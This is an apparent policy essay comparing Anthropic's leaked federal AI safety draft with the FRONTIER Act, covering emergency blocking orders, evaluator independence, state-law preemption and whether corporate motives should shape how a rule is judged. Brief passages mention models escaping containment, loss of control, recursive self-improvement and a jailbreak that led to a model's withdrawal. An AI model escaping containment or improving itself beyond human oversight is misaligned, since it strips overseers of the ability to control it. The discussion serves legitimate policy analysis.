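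The difference in who decides matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose blocking a model for six weeks costs society $4.5 billion and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $100 billion. If q is the probability of the catastrophe, blocking is worthwhile when

q × 100 > 4.5

or when q is above 4.5 percent. A Secretary who puts the chance at 10 percent should therefore act. Under the FRONTIER Act a court would probably let the order stand if the reasoning was sound. Under Anthropic's draft the judge would have to be persuaded independently. A judge might accept that a 10 percent chance is an imminent risk, but one who wanted proof that disaster was more likely than not would refuse.

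Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it requires the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. This is a flaw, though a slightly smaller one than it sounds. A court would weigh the harm of blocking a model only in a case about an imminent risk of mass casualties, so it would already be considering the danger. The FRONTIER Act also includes one balancing test, in which evaluators judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But the Secretary does not have to weigh the developer's losses before issuing an emergency order.

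### Evaluators and the rules they work under

The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire a federally licensed evaluator. To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for testing whether a company's precautions are adequate. The evaluator reports to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, and the company publishes a redacted version within 30 days. The government can order an extra assessment whenever it thinks one is necessary. An evaluator can lose its licence if it approves a model whose precautions turn out to be inadequate.

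Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only register with the Commerce Department. Politico noted that companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same clause for its annual compliance audits, as do the Massachusetts provisions, so this criticism is weaker than it looks. Both federal texts also give an evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent danger. The important difference is that under Anthropic's draft, nobody would check the evaluators.

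Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, said that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. He had explained why in July, writing about the Illinois law that Anthropic had endorsed. The company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who causes delays loses business to one who doesn't. Bullock did not blame Illinois legislators, because a state government lacks the staff to design and police a complicated audit system for companies elsewhere. Congress does not have that excuse, because the Commerce Department has decades of experience writing detailed regulations. Anthropic's draft would not let the department use that experience here.

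The FRONTIER Act also has gaps. It protects licensed evaluators from almost all lawsuits, so the threat of losing their licence is the main check on them. Except when a catastrophe is imminent, the bill leaves future regulations to set out when a company must act on an evaluator's advice. Bullock had complained that under the June version a company might hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the recommendations. The introduced bill at least requires the company to respond in writing within two weeks, and the evaluator then to give an opinion of that response.

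Rulemaking would also make the standard easier to update. The FRONTIER Act would have Commerce issue minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year, whereas only a new act of Congress could raise the standard in Anthropic's draft. Nat Purser of the AI auditing group AVERI said a law preempting state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Hashim found the draft's rigidity hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as the following year.

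In 2024, Amodei told Governor Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. Two years later, Anthropic circulated a bill under which officials could not prescribe any tests. The June framework had suggested that the company objected only to strict rules that came too early, but the draft fits better with a more lasting dislike of them.

### Preemption

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption after the June version drew criticism. That version would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, and it was unclear how broadly courts would read that phrase. The introduced bill would preempt state law on three subjects, all tied to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States would keep their general laws, as well as rules that protect children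 or govern a state's own use of AI. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so states would lose this smaller area of law permanently.

Hashim says that Anthropic's draft treats state laws mostly as the FRONTIER Act does, and that both would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft goes further by barring state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin says this "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court to restrict a frontier model. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed the next month, a federal law with Anthropic's wording might have given OpenAI a defence against some of the changes the state wants the court to order.

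The FRONTIER Act's clause on audits would very likely cover the outside evaluations in the Massachusetts bill, so Anthropic's similar clause probably would too. Anthropic had backed the Massachusetts bill in August, but by about September it was showing congressional staff a draft that would probably have overridden it.

A company can sincerely support a state law as a stopgap and still prefer a federal one. But according to Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, the company has said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only for "a very strong federal standard". A system of evaluators who certify themselves doesn't meet that standard. Massachusetts would instead have its attorney general set standards for who may be an evaluator.

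OpenAI had meanwhile backed the independent reviews in the FRONTIER Act. On this clause, its public position was stricter than Anthropic's private one, the reverse of their positions in Massachusetts. OpenAI risked little by praising part of a bill that may never pass, so this is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI. Under the bill, Google, Meta and Microsoft would all have to use a licensed evaluator and obey orders that take effect before a court has ruled. A company's view of those two clauses would be more informative than its view of federal regulation in general.

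### Where the draft is stricter

Hashim, who wrote one of the harshest criticisms, acknowledged that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. The draft has good provisions on how AI companies protect their systems, and it deals with models that escape containment and the risks of automating AI research.

The FRONTIER Act also requires companies to secure their model weights and to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody is hurt. But it does not list automated AI research as a catastrophic risk. That is a significant omission if systems that speed up their own development are the most likely to advance faster than their developers' precautions. A duty to address this risk would most affect the companies that automate the most of their research, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. Anthropic would have left the subject out of its draft if it had only wanted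 to reduce its own obligations.

These provisions don't make up for the weak enforcement. A containment rule deters little if the person checking compliance depends on the company for future work and the government cannot define good containment.

The draft's mildness also suggests which kind of self-interest might be involved. If Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors, as David Sacks alleges, it would want expensive evaluations and demanding federal standards, which it could meet and smaller rivals could not. Anthropic proposed cheap evaluations and no standards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reported that some social media users raised the concern about open-source competitors again in December, but the draft gives that concern little support. The draft looks much more like forestalling, which is how Hashim saw it. Stronger state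 laws were close, accidents over the summer had made Congress more willing to act, and a weak federal law with broad preemption would have settled the matter with light requirements.

### Cimino's reply in October

*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as "on the defensive" by October 20. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company promised to revise the draft. Cimino's statement was the fullest reply, and *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answered it point by point.

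Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework could look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like in law. Mowshowitz acknowledged that nobody circulates an ideal bill. He objected that bargaining starts from the first text, so Anthropic had shown it would accept something even weaker than the draft.

Cimino made concessions on preemption. He wanted it to be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and said that a new version would make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He said the draft included preemption because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit regulation somewhere. The history of the FRONTIER Act supports this explanation, since Obernolte insisted on preemption before he would agree to anything else.

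Mowshowitz conceded less on the power to block a model. Cimino argued that the government could abuse this substantial power, and that courts already act quickly in emergencies over workplace safety and chemicals. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while a mistake with a frontier model could be impossible to undo. He added that under the workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Cimino's comparison therefore supports a court procedure in general, but not one as demanding as the draft's. Cimino also said that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

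Cimino said the draft took its definition of a catastrophe from California law, and that it was probably time to look at the definition again. Mowshowitz thought the definition had always been a compromise with industry, and that events had made it outdated. He cited the Hugging Face attack, which California had found too minor to report under SB 53.

Both sides were partly right about whether the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. Cimino said the draft left the federal government's export controls and national security powers alone, so federal officials would lose no authority. State courts, however, would lose some of their current powers.

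### Amodei's reply in December

In early December Amodei said that he had not read the draft. According to EconoTimes, he said that it was not a formal bill and that his team had written it because some congressional offices asked for language reflecting Anthropic's approach. He said that the team had gone beyond its task by turning a set of concepts into a complete document, and that the draft's wording on preemption was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

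If he hadn't read the draft, it is little evidence of his own beliefs, but it is still some evidence about the company, because companies make requests through their lobbyists. ExxonMobil, too, said that the lobbyists in the Unearthed recordings did not speak for its policy. In October, an Anthropic spokesperson had also called the text a bill and said that it represented the framework.

Turning a framework of a few pages into law means filling many gaps, which leaves room for drafting errors. Careless drafting should produce mistakes in both directions, but nearly all the ones critics found lighten the duties of frontier developers or make them harder to enforce: no standards for evaluators, no deference to officials, a one-sided list of harms and a bar on state orders. Critics were looking for weaknesses, though, and would not have complained about a clause that was too strict. Still, Amodei's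 admission covers only the preemption wording. The provisions on evaluators and the role of the court were at least as important, and if he thinks the team got those right, the objection to them stands.

He promised to take part in state and federal lobbying himself over the following months, which will make it harder to blame his staff for the next text.

### A company that the government had already shut down

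Another explanation for the draft is the Trump administration's action on June 12, when it used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, which the company had just released. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from everyone. Techdirt reported that Anthropic also shut off Mythos 5, that the trigger was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

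This troubled even Bullock, who wants strong federal powers. He wrote that officials had relied on possibly questionable legal authority that Congress never designed for AI, and had given the company no due process. After that, a company might want a judge involved before the government can switch off its product again, whatever it thinks about safety. Hashim read the draft as the work of a company protecting itself from "a capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz was less kind, writing that Anthropic was more afraid of having rules enforced against it than of a government unable to enforce rules against everyone.

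The dates fit. The June framework, which gave the government a blocking power, was already public by the day of the shutdown, and the version with the judge came afterwards.

Fear of arbitrary power explains the court petition, the lack of deference and the attention to a developer's losses. It might also explain why Commerce couldn't set standards, since a hostile official could write standards aimed at one company. But it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves, and it explains the preemption of state laws even less, because no state had shut down Anthropic's models.

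The FRONTIER Act also protects companies from a repeat of June, and in one way it does so better than Anthropic's draft. It makes the Secretary's emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to stop any other action taken on that ground. Officials might avoid the clause by giving a different reason, but Anthropic's draft, by Cimino's account, leaves export controls untouched. A company whose main fear was another sudden use of export controls should have copied the FRONTIER Act's clause. It may have thought that the White House would never accept the clause, or that six weeks without a judge was too much to accept in return.

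The events of June probably shaped the blocking procedure, while ordinary commercial caution better explains the provisions on evaluators and preemption. Neither motive amounts to excluding rivals or to principled support for regulation, although limits on arbitrary power would protect other companies and the public as well as Anthropic.

### The pacing essays

While the draft was circulating, Amodei was publicly asking for much more. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in early autumn, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with the industry to control the speed of development, and the United States would seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President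 Trump on September 29, encouraged steps similar to the first.

In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a federal law:

- requirements to assess the risks of a model
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators, who work inside the company
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human help
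- pacing, which means slowing the whole frontier enough to manage the risks.

The last two go far beyond the FRONTIER Act and could cost Anthropic more than any bill it has endorsed. He still opposed a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". In the model of endorsement, that means p is small. Anthropic risks little by calling for a speed limit that Congress is unlikely to pass, just as ExxonMobil risked little by supporting a carbon tax. Congressional offices had asked for the draft bill, however, so its wording had a real chance of becoming law, and there Anthropic asked for something mild. One would expect a company that is forestalling to make strict requests only when they are unlikely to become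 law.

The same facts can be read innocently. Cimino said in October that the pacing ideas were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could be turned into legislation. That explains why the draft had no speed limits, but not why it had no standards for evaluators, an old idea that the FRONTIER Act had already put into legal language. Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts bill also counts in its favour.

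### Voluntary steps, and a wait that rivals do not share

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow the five principles voluntarily and hoped to make its commitments more formal over time. Such steps are better evidence than the essays because they burden the company whether or not Congress acts.

The clearest example is the use of embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have much the same access as its employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. The company cannot veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. This arrangement is stricter in practice than anything in Anthropic's draft bill, under which an evaluator might see only what a company chose to show. It also weakens the idea that Anthropic wanted lenient evaluators because it had something to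 hide. But Anthropic selected METR, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

Anthropic has also proposed that the law require a waiting period, and it is trying one voluntarily. The two affect competition differently. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival. If every company must wait 30 days, all new models arrive a month later and Anthropic is still 60 days ahead. If Anthropic alone waits 30 days, its lead falls to 30 days. A legally required wait might also be profitable. In the model by Salop and colleagues, a rule that slows every firm can work like an agreement to cut output, and a leading company may welcome a rule that preserves its position.

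Waiting a day voluntarily is therefore a more convincing sacrifice than asking the law to make every company wait a day. But a voluntary wait is easier to abandon, and a trial much shorter than the proposed legal period would prove less. The hardest test will come when a competitor is about to release a better model and Anthropic has to decide whether to finish its wait.

### What the advocacy has cost

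Anthropic has told investors in its stock-market filing that the policies it supports could increase its own regulatory burdens and slow its growth relative to competitors. Taken literally, this is an admission that the company does not profit from the rules it asks for, which is what the burden test checks.

The warning in the filing deserves little weight, because companies list every risk they can think of in such filings to avoid being sued by investors over an omission. It would appear whether the danger was large or tiny, and even a company that expected to gain from regulation would have good reason to include it. The filing is useful mainly against the strongest form of Sacks's accusation. If Anthropic were confident that regulation would cripple its rivals, it would be odd to warn investors of the opposite.

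Amodei has also written that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold during the period of its advocacy. This shows that advocating regulation has not ruined Anthropic, but not whether it helped or hurt, because nobody knows how much the valuation would have risen without it. If it would have risen sevenfold, the advocacy cost investors a seventh of what the company would have been worth. If it would have risen fivefold, the advocacy gained them many times what it cost. Rapidly growing demand for AI probably accounts for most of the rise.

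Amodei's account of recruitment is better evidence on this point. In the November essay he wrote that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down. He said those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that he sees a similar effect with customers. He offered this as proof that good conduct spreads. It also means that r, the reputational gain in the model of endorsement, is large for Anthropic and includes access to scarce engineers. In the same essay he said that the company had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Both claims can be true, but the gains in recruits and customers make it harder to tell how much the company gave up overall.

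Bullock has demanded that Anthropic be judged by its actions, which so far are mixed. It opened itself to METR and supported Massachusetts, but it also gave Congress a bill with unlicensed evaluators. Narrower preemption in the revised draft would not tell us much, since Anthropic has already promised it under pressure. Accepting licensed evaluators and letting Commerce write standards would tell us more, because nobody has yet forced the company to make those two concessions.

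## Whether a company's motives matter when judging the rule

Suppose Anthropic's internal messages became public and showed that it had written its federal draft purely for profit. Members of Congress would still have to decide whether the draft would make a good law, and it isn't obvious that the messages should change their votes. Philosophers have studied the more general question of when a claim's origin bears on whether it is true.

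### The case for ignoring motives

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents would not otherwise elect her. It doesn't follow that her position is wrong. Klement adds that if the position had cost her campaign contributions, we might admire her courage, but it would not follow that she was right. Likewise, a company that backs a bill at a loss sends a costly signal about itself, but the bill may still be a bad one.

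The argument for ignoring a company's motives goes like this:

1. A law is good or bad because of its effects.
2. Its effects depend on what it requires, how officials enforce it, and how companies and the public respond.
3. A company's reasons for supporting the law are none of these things.
4. So if two laws have the same text, enforcement and response, they are equally good, even if the backer of one wanted to save lives and the backer of the other wanted to ruin a competitor.

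The 2009 tobacco law is a good test case, because Philip Morris's papers leave little doubt that the company acted out of self-interest. But the law required the same warnings on cigarette packs whatever the company's executives hoped to gain. A senator who voted no solely because of the company's motives would have rejected the warnings over something that had no effect on them. The health groups did better by judging the bill on its contents.

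Opponents of regulation can use the argument too. The R Street Institute accepts that many AI safety advocates are sincere, but says the laws they support can burden small firms as much as if the industry had lobbied for them directly. If a particular law does this, its supporters' sincerity does not justify it.

One could dispute the first step, since a law that a company has in effect bought may be unjust even if it does some good. The third step is weaker. Philip Morris later sued over the graphic warnings, and its parent opposed a ban on menthol. A legislator who knew why the company had wanted the law might have foreseen both.

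### When legislators have to take a company's word

The Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes arguments from testimony. Facts about a speaker are irrelevant to the reasoning in an argument, because listeners can check it for themselves, but they can be relevant to testimony, which listeners have to accept or reject on the speaker's word. A legislator can check OpenAI's argument that state AI laws conflict with one another by reading the laws, but OpenAI holds the evidence for its claim that frequent evaluations would slow its releases.

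*The Genetic Fallacy*, on Read the Sequences, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. People who can't search through all the possible moves trust its advice because they understand how the program produces it. Similarly, a legislator who can't work out what a safety test would cost has to ask what produced the company's estimate.

The philosopher David Hume thought we should believe testimony only as far as experience has shown such reports to be reliable, while Thomas Reid thought we may trust people until we have a reason not to. On either view, a speaker's large financial stake in the answer is a reason for caution.

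But being cautious about a source does not mean believing the opposite of what it says. Klement points out that an unreliable source is rarely "anti-reliable", meaning wrong much more often than right. Even a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random is right half the time.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a proposed safety test is too expensive to be practical, and a company says that it is. If the test really is too expensive, any company would say so 95 percent of the time. If it isn't, a candid company would still say so 10 percent of the time and a self-interested one 80 percent (all these figures are invented). The legislator should raise the estimate to 80 percent if the company is candid, but only to 34 percent if it is self-interested. The self-interested company's complaint is very weak evidence that the test is too expensive, but it gives the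 legislator no reason to lower the estimate.

A company's claim is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interest. Suppose the self-interested company would call the test affordable 20 percent of the time when it is and 5 percent of the time when it isn't. If it does, the legislator's estimate of the probability that the test is too expensive should fall from 30 percent to about 10 percent. This reasoning holds only if the company would rather avoid the test. If it expects the test to hurt its rivals more, calling the test affordable is not an admission against interest.

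Legislators can make this adjustment without knowing a company's motives. A conflict of interest arises when people rely on the judgment of someone who has a stake that could distort it, even if that person is honest. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, however sure she is that she would be fair. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) takes this view of Dario Amodei. Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says about AI's dangers, but also that commercial ambition can warp good intentions in predictable ways. So when legislators have to rely on a company's word, they may learn more from its financial position than from its sincerity.

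Klement also describes a kind of argument that often comes up in debates about AI, in which someone concludes that a belief is true because its truth would best explain why people hold it. An example is "Even the companies say their products are dangerous, and why would they say that if it weren't so?" One can fairly reply that the companies might profit from the regulation that fear would bring, which would also explain what they say. But this reply defeats only that one argument. It doesn't show that the products are safe, and it has no bearing on other evidence, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

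### What reading the text can't settle

A company's motives affect a bill partly by affecting how the company drafts it. If that were the only way they mattered, a legislator who fully understood the text could ignore them:

P(good law | text, motive) = P(good law | text)

Once we know a law's text, learning the company's motive doesn't change the probability that the law is good. Statisticians say the text "screens off" the motive.

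A company can still change what a law does after the vote by commenting on draft regulations, negotiating with inspectors, bringing lawsuits and asking for amendments. Its motive therefore matters when judging the rule, because the motive helps predict conduct that the text doesn't determine.

It is also hard to notice what a drafter left out of a bill just by reading it. Each clause may look like an improvement on having no law, but the better comparison is with the bill legislators would have written without the company's help. Knowing the company's motives helps readers decide where to look for gaps. A company trying to forestall stricter rules is likely to leave out enforcement powers, and one trying to exclude rivals is likely to leave out exemptions.

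Once someone has found a flaw in a proposed rule, the objection no longer depends on the motives of the company behind it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted that Anthropic's leaked draft was better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. The same criticism would apply if a safety group had written the draft with good intentions.

### Three separate questions

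Debates about AI companies often treat as one question whether a rule is good, whether its advocate's testimony is reliable, and whether the advocate deserves praise or trust. The answers can differ widely, as some of the companies' critics show. A writer in The New Republic describes Amodei and Altman as executives with a financial interest in the rules they get, but still wants stringent regulation of their products. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf has a higher opinion of Amodei's character than either of them seems to, but rejects Amodei's plan because he thinks it lets the industry police itself.

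It is easy to slide from questioning a company's motives to judging the rule it supports. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says it is fair to be somewhat skeptical about Amodei's motives, given how much money he has at stake. That is a reasonable comment on his testimony. The column then says that stricter regulation would probably entrench Anthropic. This is a claim about the rules, and it needs evidence about who would bear their costs.

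The four tests mostly address the third question, whether the advocate deserves praise or trust. The answer matters to engineers choosing an employer and to officials deciding how much to leave to a company's discretion. Whether a company deserves praise depends on what it has already given up, while whether it deserves trust depends on what it is likely to do next. When Bullock demanded that people judge Anthropic by its actions, he was asking about trust. A company could deserve praise for an expensive campaign for a bill that legislators should reject.

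### The accusers and their interests

According to Fortune, the theory behind David Sacks's October 2025 accusation is that Anthropic uses fear to get strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models. In August 2026, Sacks also argued that a regulator would make companies queue for approval and handicap the United States against China. He called such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers.

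His second argument doesn't depend on motive, because long queues would be a serious problem even if everyone who supported the agency were sincere. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, although big chains probably find it easier to comply. The example shows that regulation can leave plenty of competition, but it doesn't quite address the point about queues, since restaurants don't need approval for each new dish.

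Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. He pointed to exemptions based on revenue and model-training spending. That is a good answer to the charge of excluding rivals, but not to the charge of forestalling.

The columnist Timothy Carney thinks "capture" is too weak a word. According to the summary of his column *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026), big business doesn't need to capture the regulations because it fathered them. This would be wrong as a description of the state laws, since legislators wrote SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and much of the industry fought both. It is closer to the truth about the standards that the companies were proposing for themselves when the column appeared in September.

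Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, which sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, also from September 2026, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but accuses the largest American companies of forming a cartel. He objects that they want to bend competition rules, write the safety standards and decide how fast the technology advances. His objection is a serious economic one because competitors who agree to slow down may also be agreeing to limit supply.

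Gomez compares their plan to the history of credit ratings. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three rating agencies official status without publishing any criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds. Gomez says there were still only three agencies by 2000. The commission had recognized a few others, but mergers had brought the number back down. The agencies later gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages and helped bring on the financial crisis.

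Gomez, who runs Cohere, has interests of his own. In June, Fortune (2026) reported his view that "we have to back champions and not spread our bets". Cohere was then buying the German company Aleph Alpha in a deal that would value the combined company at around $20 billion. It would be an obvious champion for Canada and Germany to back. If governments favoured Cohere over companies with better products, its extra income would be a rent. A country might still have good reason to pay for a domestic supplier, especially after the United States temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5.

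Defenders of the AI companies reply that a charge of capture can itself serve businesses that want no rules. Gizmodo made the same charge against Sacks, a venture capitalist who made much of his fortune from technology companies and was advising the White House on technology. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz said in 2023 that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel" (Fortune, 2023). *How 'Regulatory Capture' Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (Andreessen, 2014) had a similar message long before the AI debate, which makes it less likely that he invented the argument to protect his AI investments. But his firm was already investing in startups in 2014, so his views have matched his interests all along.

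The companies' defenders can have interests too. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side against Sacks. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board at the time.

Accusing a company of regulatory capture is as easy as endorsing a bill. Both a sincere opponent of monopoly and an investor hoping to avoid all regulation would do it. We can test the objection by checking whether it shrinks when legislators address it, which was also the best test of BP's objections to Washington's carbon tax. If the worry is that a law will crush startups, exempting small companies should largely resolve it.

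Sacks does badly on this check. He made his accusation two weeks after California enacted a law that exempted small companies from most of its duties, and by August 2026 he was objecting to any regulatory agency for AI. Andreessen Horowitz also seems hard to satisfy with exemptions. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech* that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and not its development. Someone can hold that view on principle, but then the danger to startups is not their main reason for opposing a law on development. Gomez is harder to judge, because he says he wants rules. It would help if he named a binding rule he would support that covered Cohere.

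None of this shows that the accusers are wrong. In an example from LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy*, a president dismisses a senator's criticism as "politically motivated" without answering it. An AI company that dismissed Gomez as a jealous competitor would make the same mistake, since anyone can look up the history of the rating agencies without trusting him.

### How much weight to give motives

As a working rule, motives matter more the more a law depends on officials' discretion, on facts outsiders can't verify, or on later revision.

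Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public if everything went well. Let d be the share of that value that depends on later decisions or on the companies' own information, and let s be the chance that the companies manage to bend those decisions in their favour, in which case the public loses that share. The law's expected value is then

100 × (1 − d × s)

A company's motives and influence both affect s. Suppose s is 0.2 when the companies mean well and 0.8 when they don't. If d is 0.1, the law is worth 98 or 92 respectively, so their motives hardly matter. If d is 0.7, it is worth 86 or 44. If each law costs the public 50, the law with the lower d is worth passing either way, but the other is worth passing only if the companies mean well.

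A fixed duty to disclose has a low d. If a law requires a company to publish its safety framework by a certain date, anyone can check whether it has done so, and a legislator can support the duty without caring whether Anthropic backed it out of conviction or for publicity. Definitions are the exception. California's duty to report incidents also looked fixed, but its wording left out the Hugging Face attack, so legislators should ask who wanted a definition narrowed and why.

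Industry-paid evaluators are at the other end of the scale. Someone has to decide who qualifies as an evaluator, how much access they get and which precautions are good enough. Karpf argues that pay alone could ruin the arrangement. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He says evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people who have invested in Anthropic. He adds that the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison are there only because the government requires them. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

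METR has questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report, which is some evidence against this prediction. But Anthropic could tolerate that criticism, and findings that threatened to delay an important release would be a harder test of an evaluator's independence.

Legislators can lower d instead of trying to work out what the companies want. A regulator could assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all large developers. It could also publish the criteria for new evaluators, which the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to do for rating agencies, and bar evaluators from working for a developer they have recently assessed. When AI companies offered to set standards jointly with governments, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society joined in setting the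 standards and the results were enforceable.

A rule is hardest to protect from company influence when it is revised. A test written in 2026 may be useless by 2028, so somebody must have the power to change it, and each change gives the companies another chance to make claims about cost and feasibility that only they can check. Officials can, however, compare a company's past claims with what happened. If a company said that a 72-hour reporting deadline was unworkable and then met it without trouble, officials should give less weight to its next warning.
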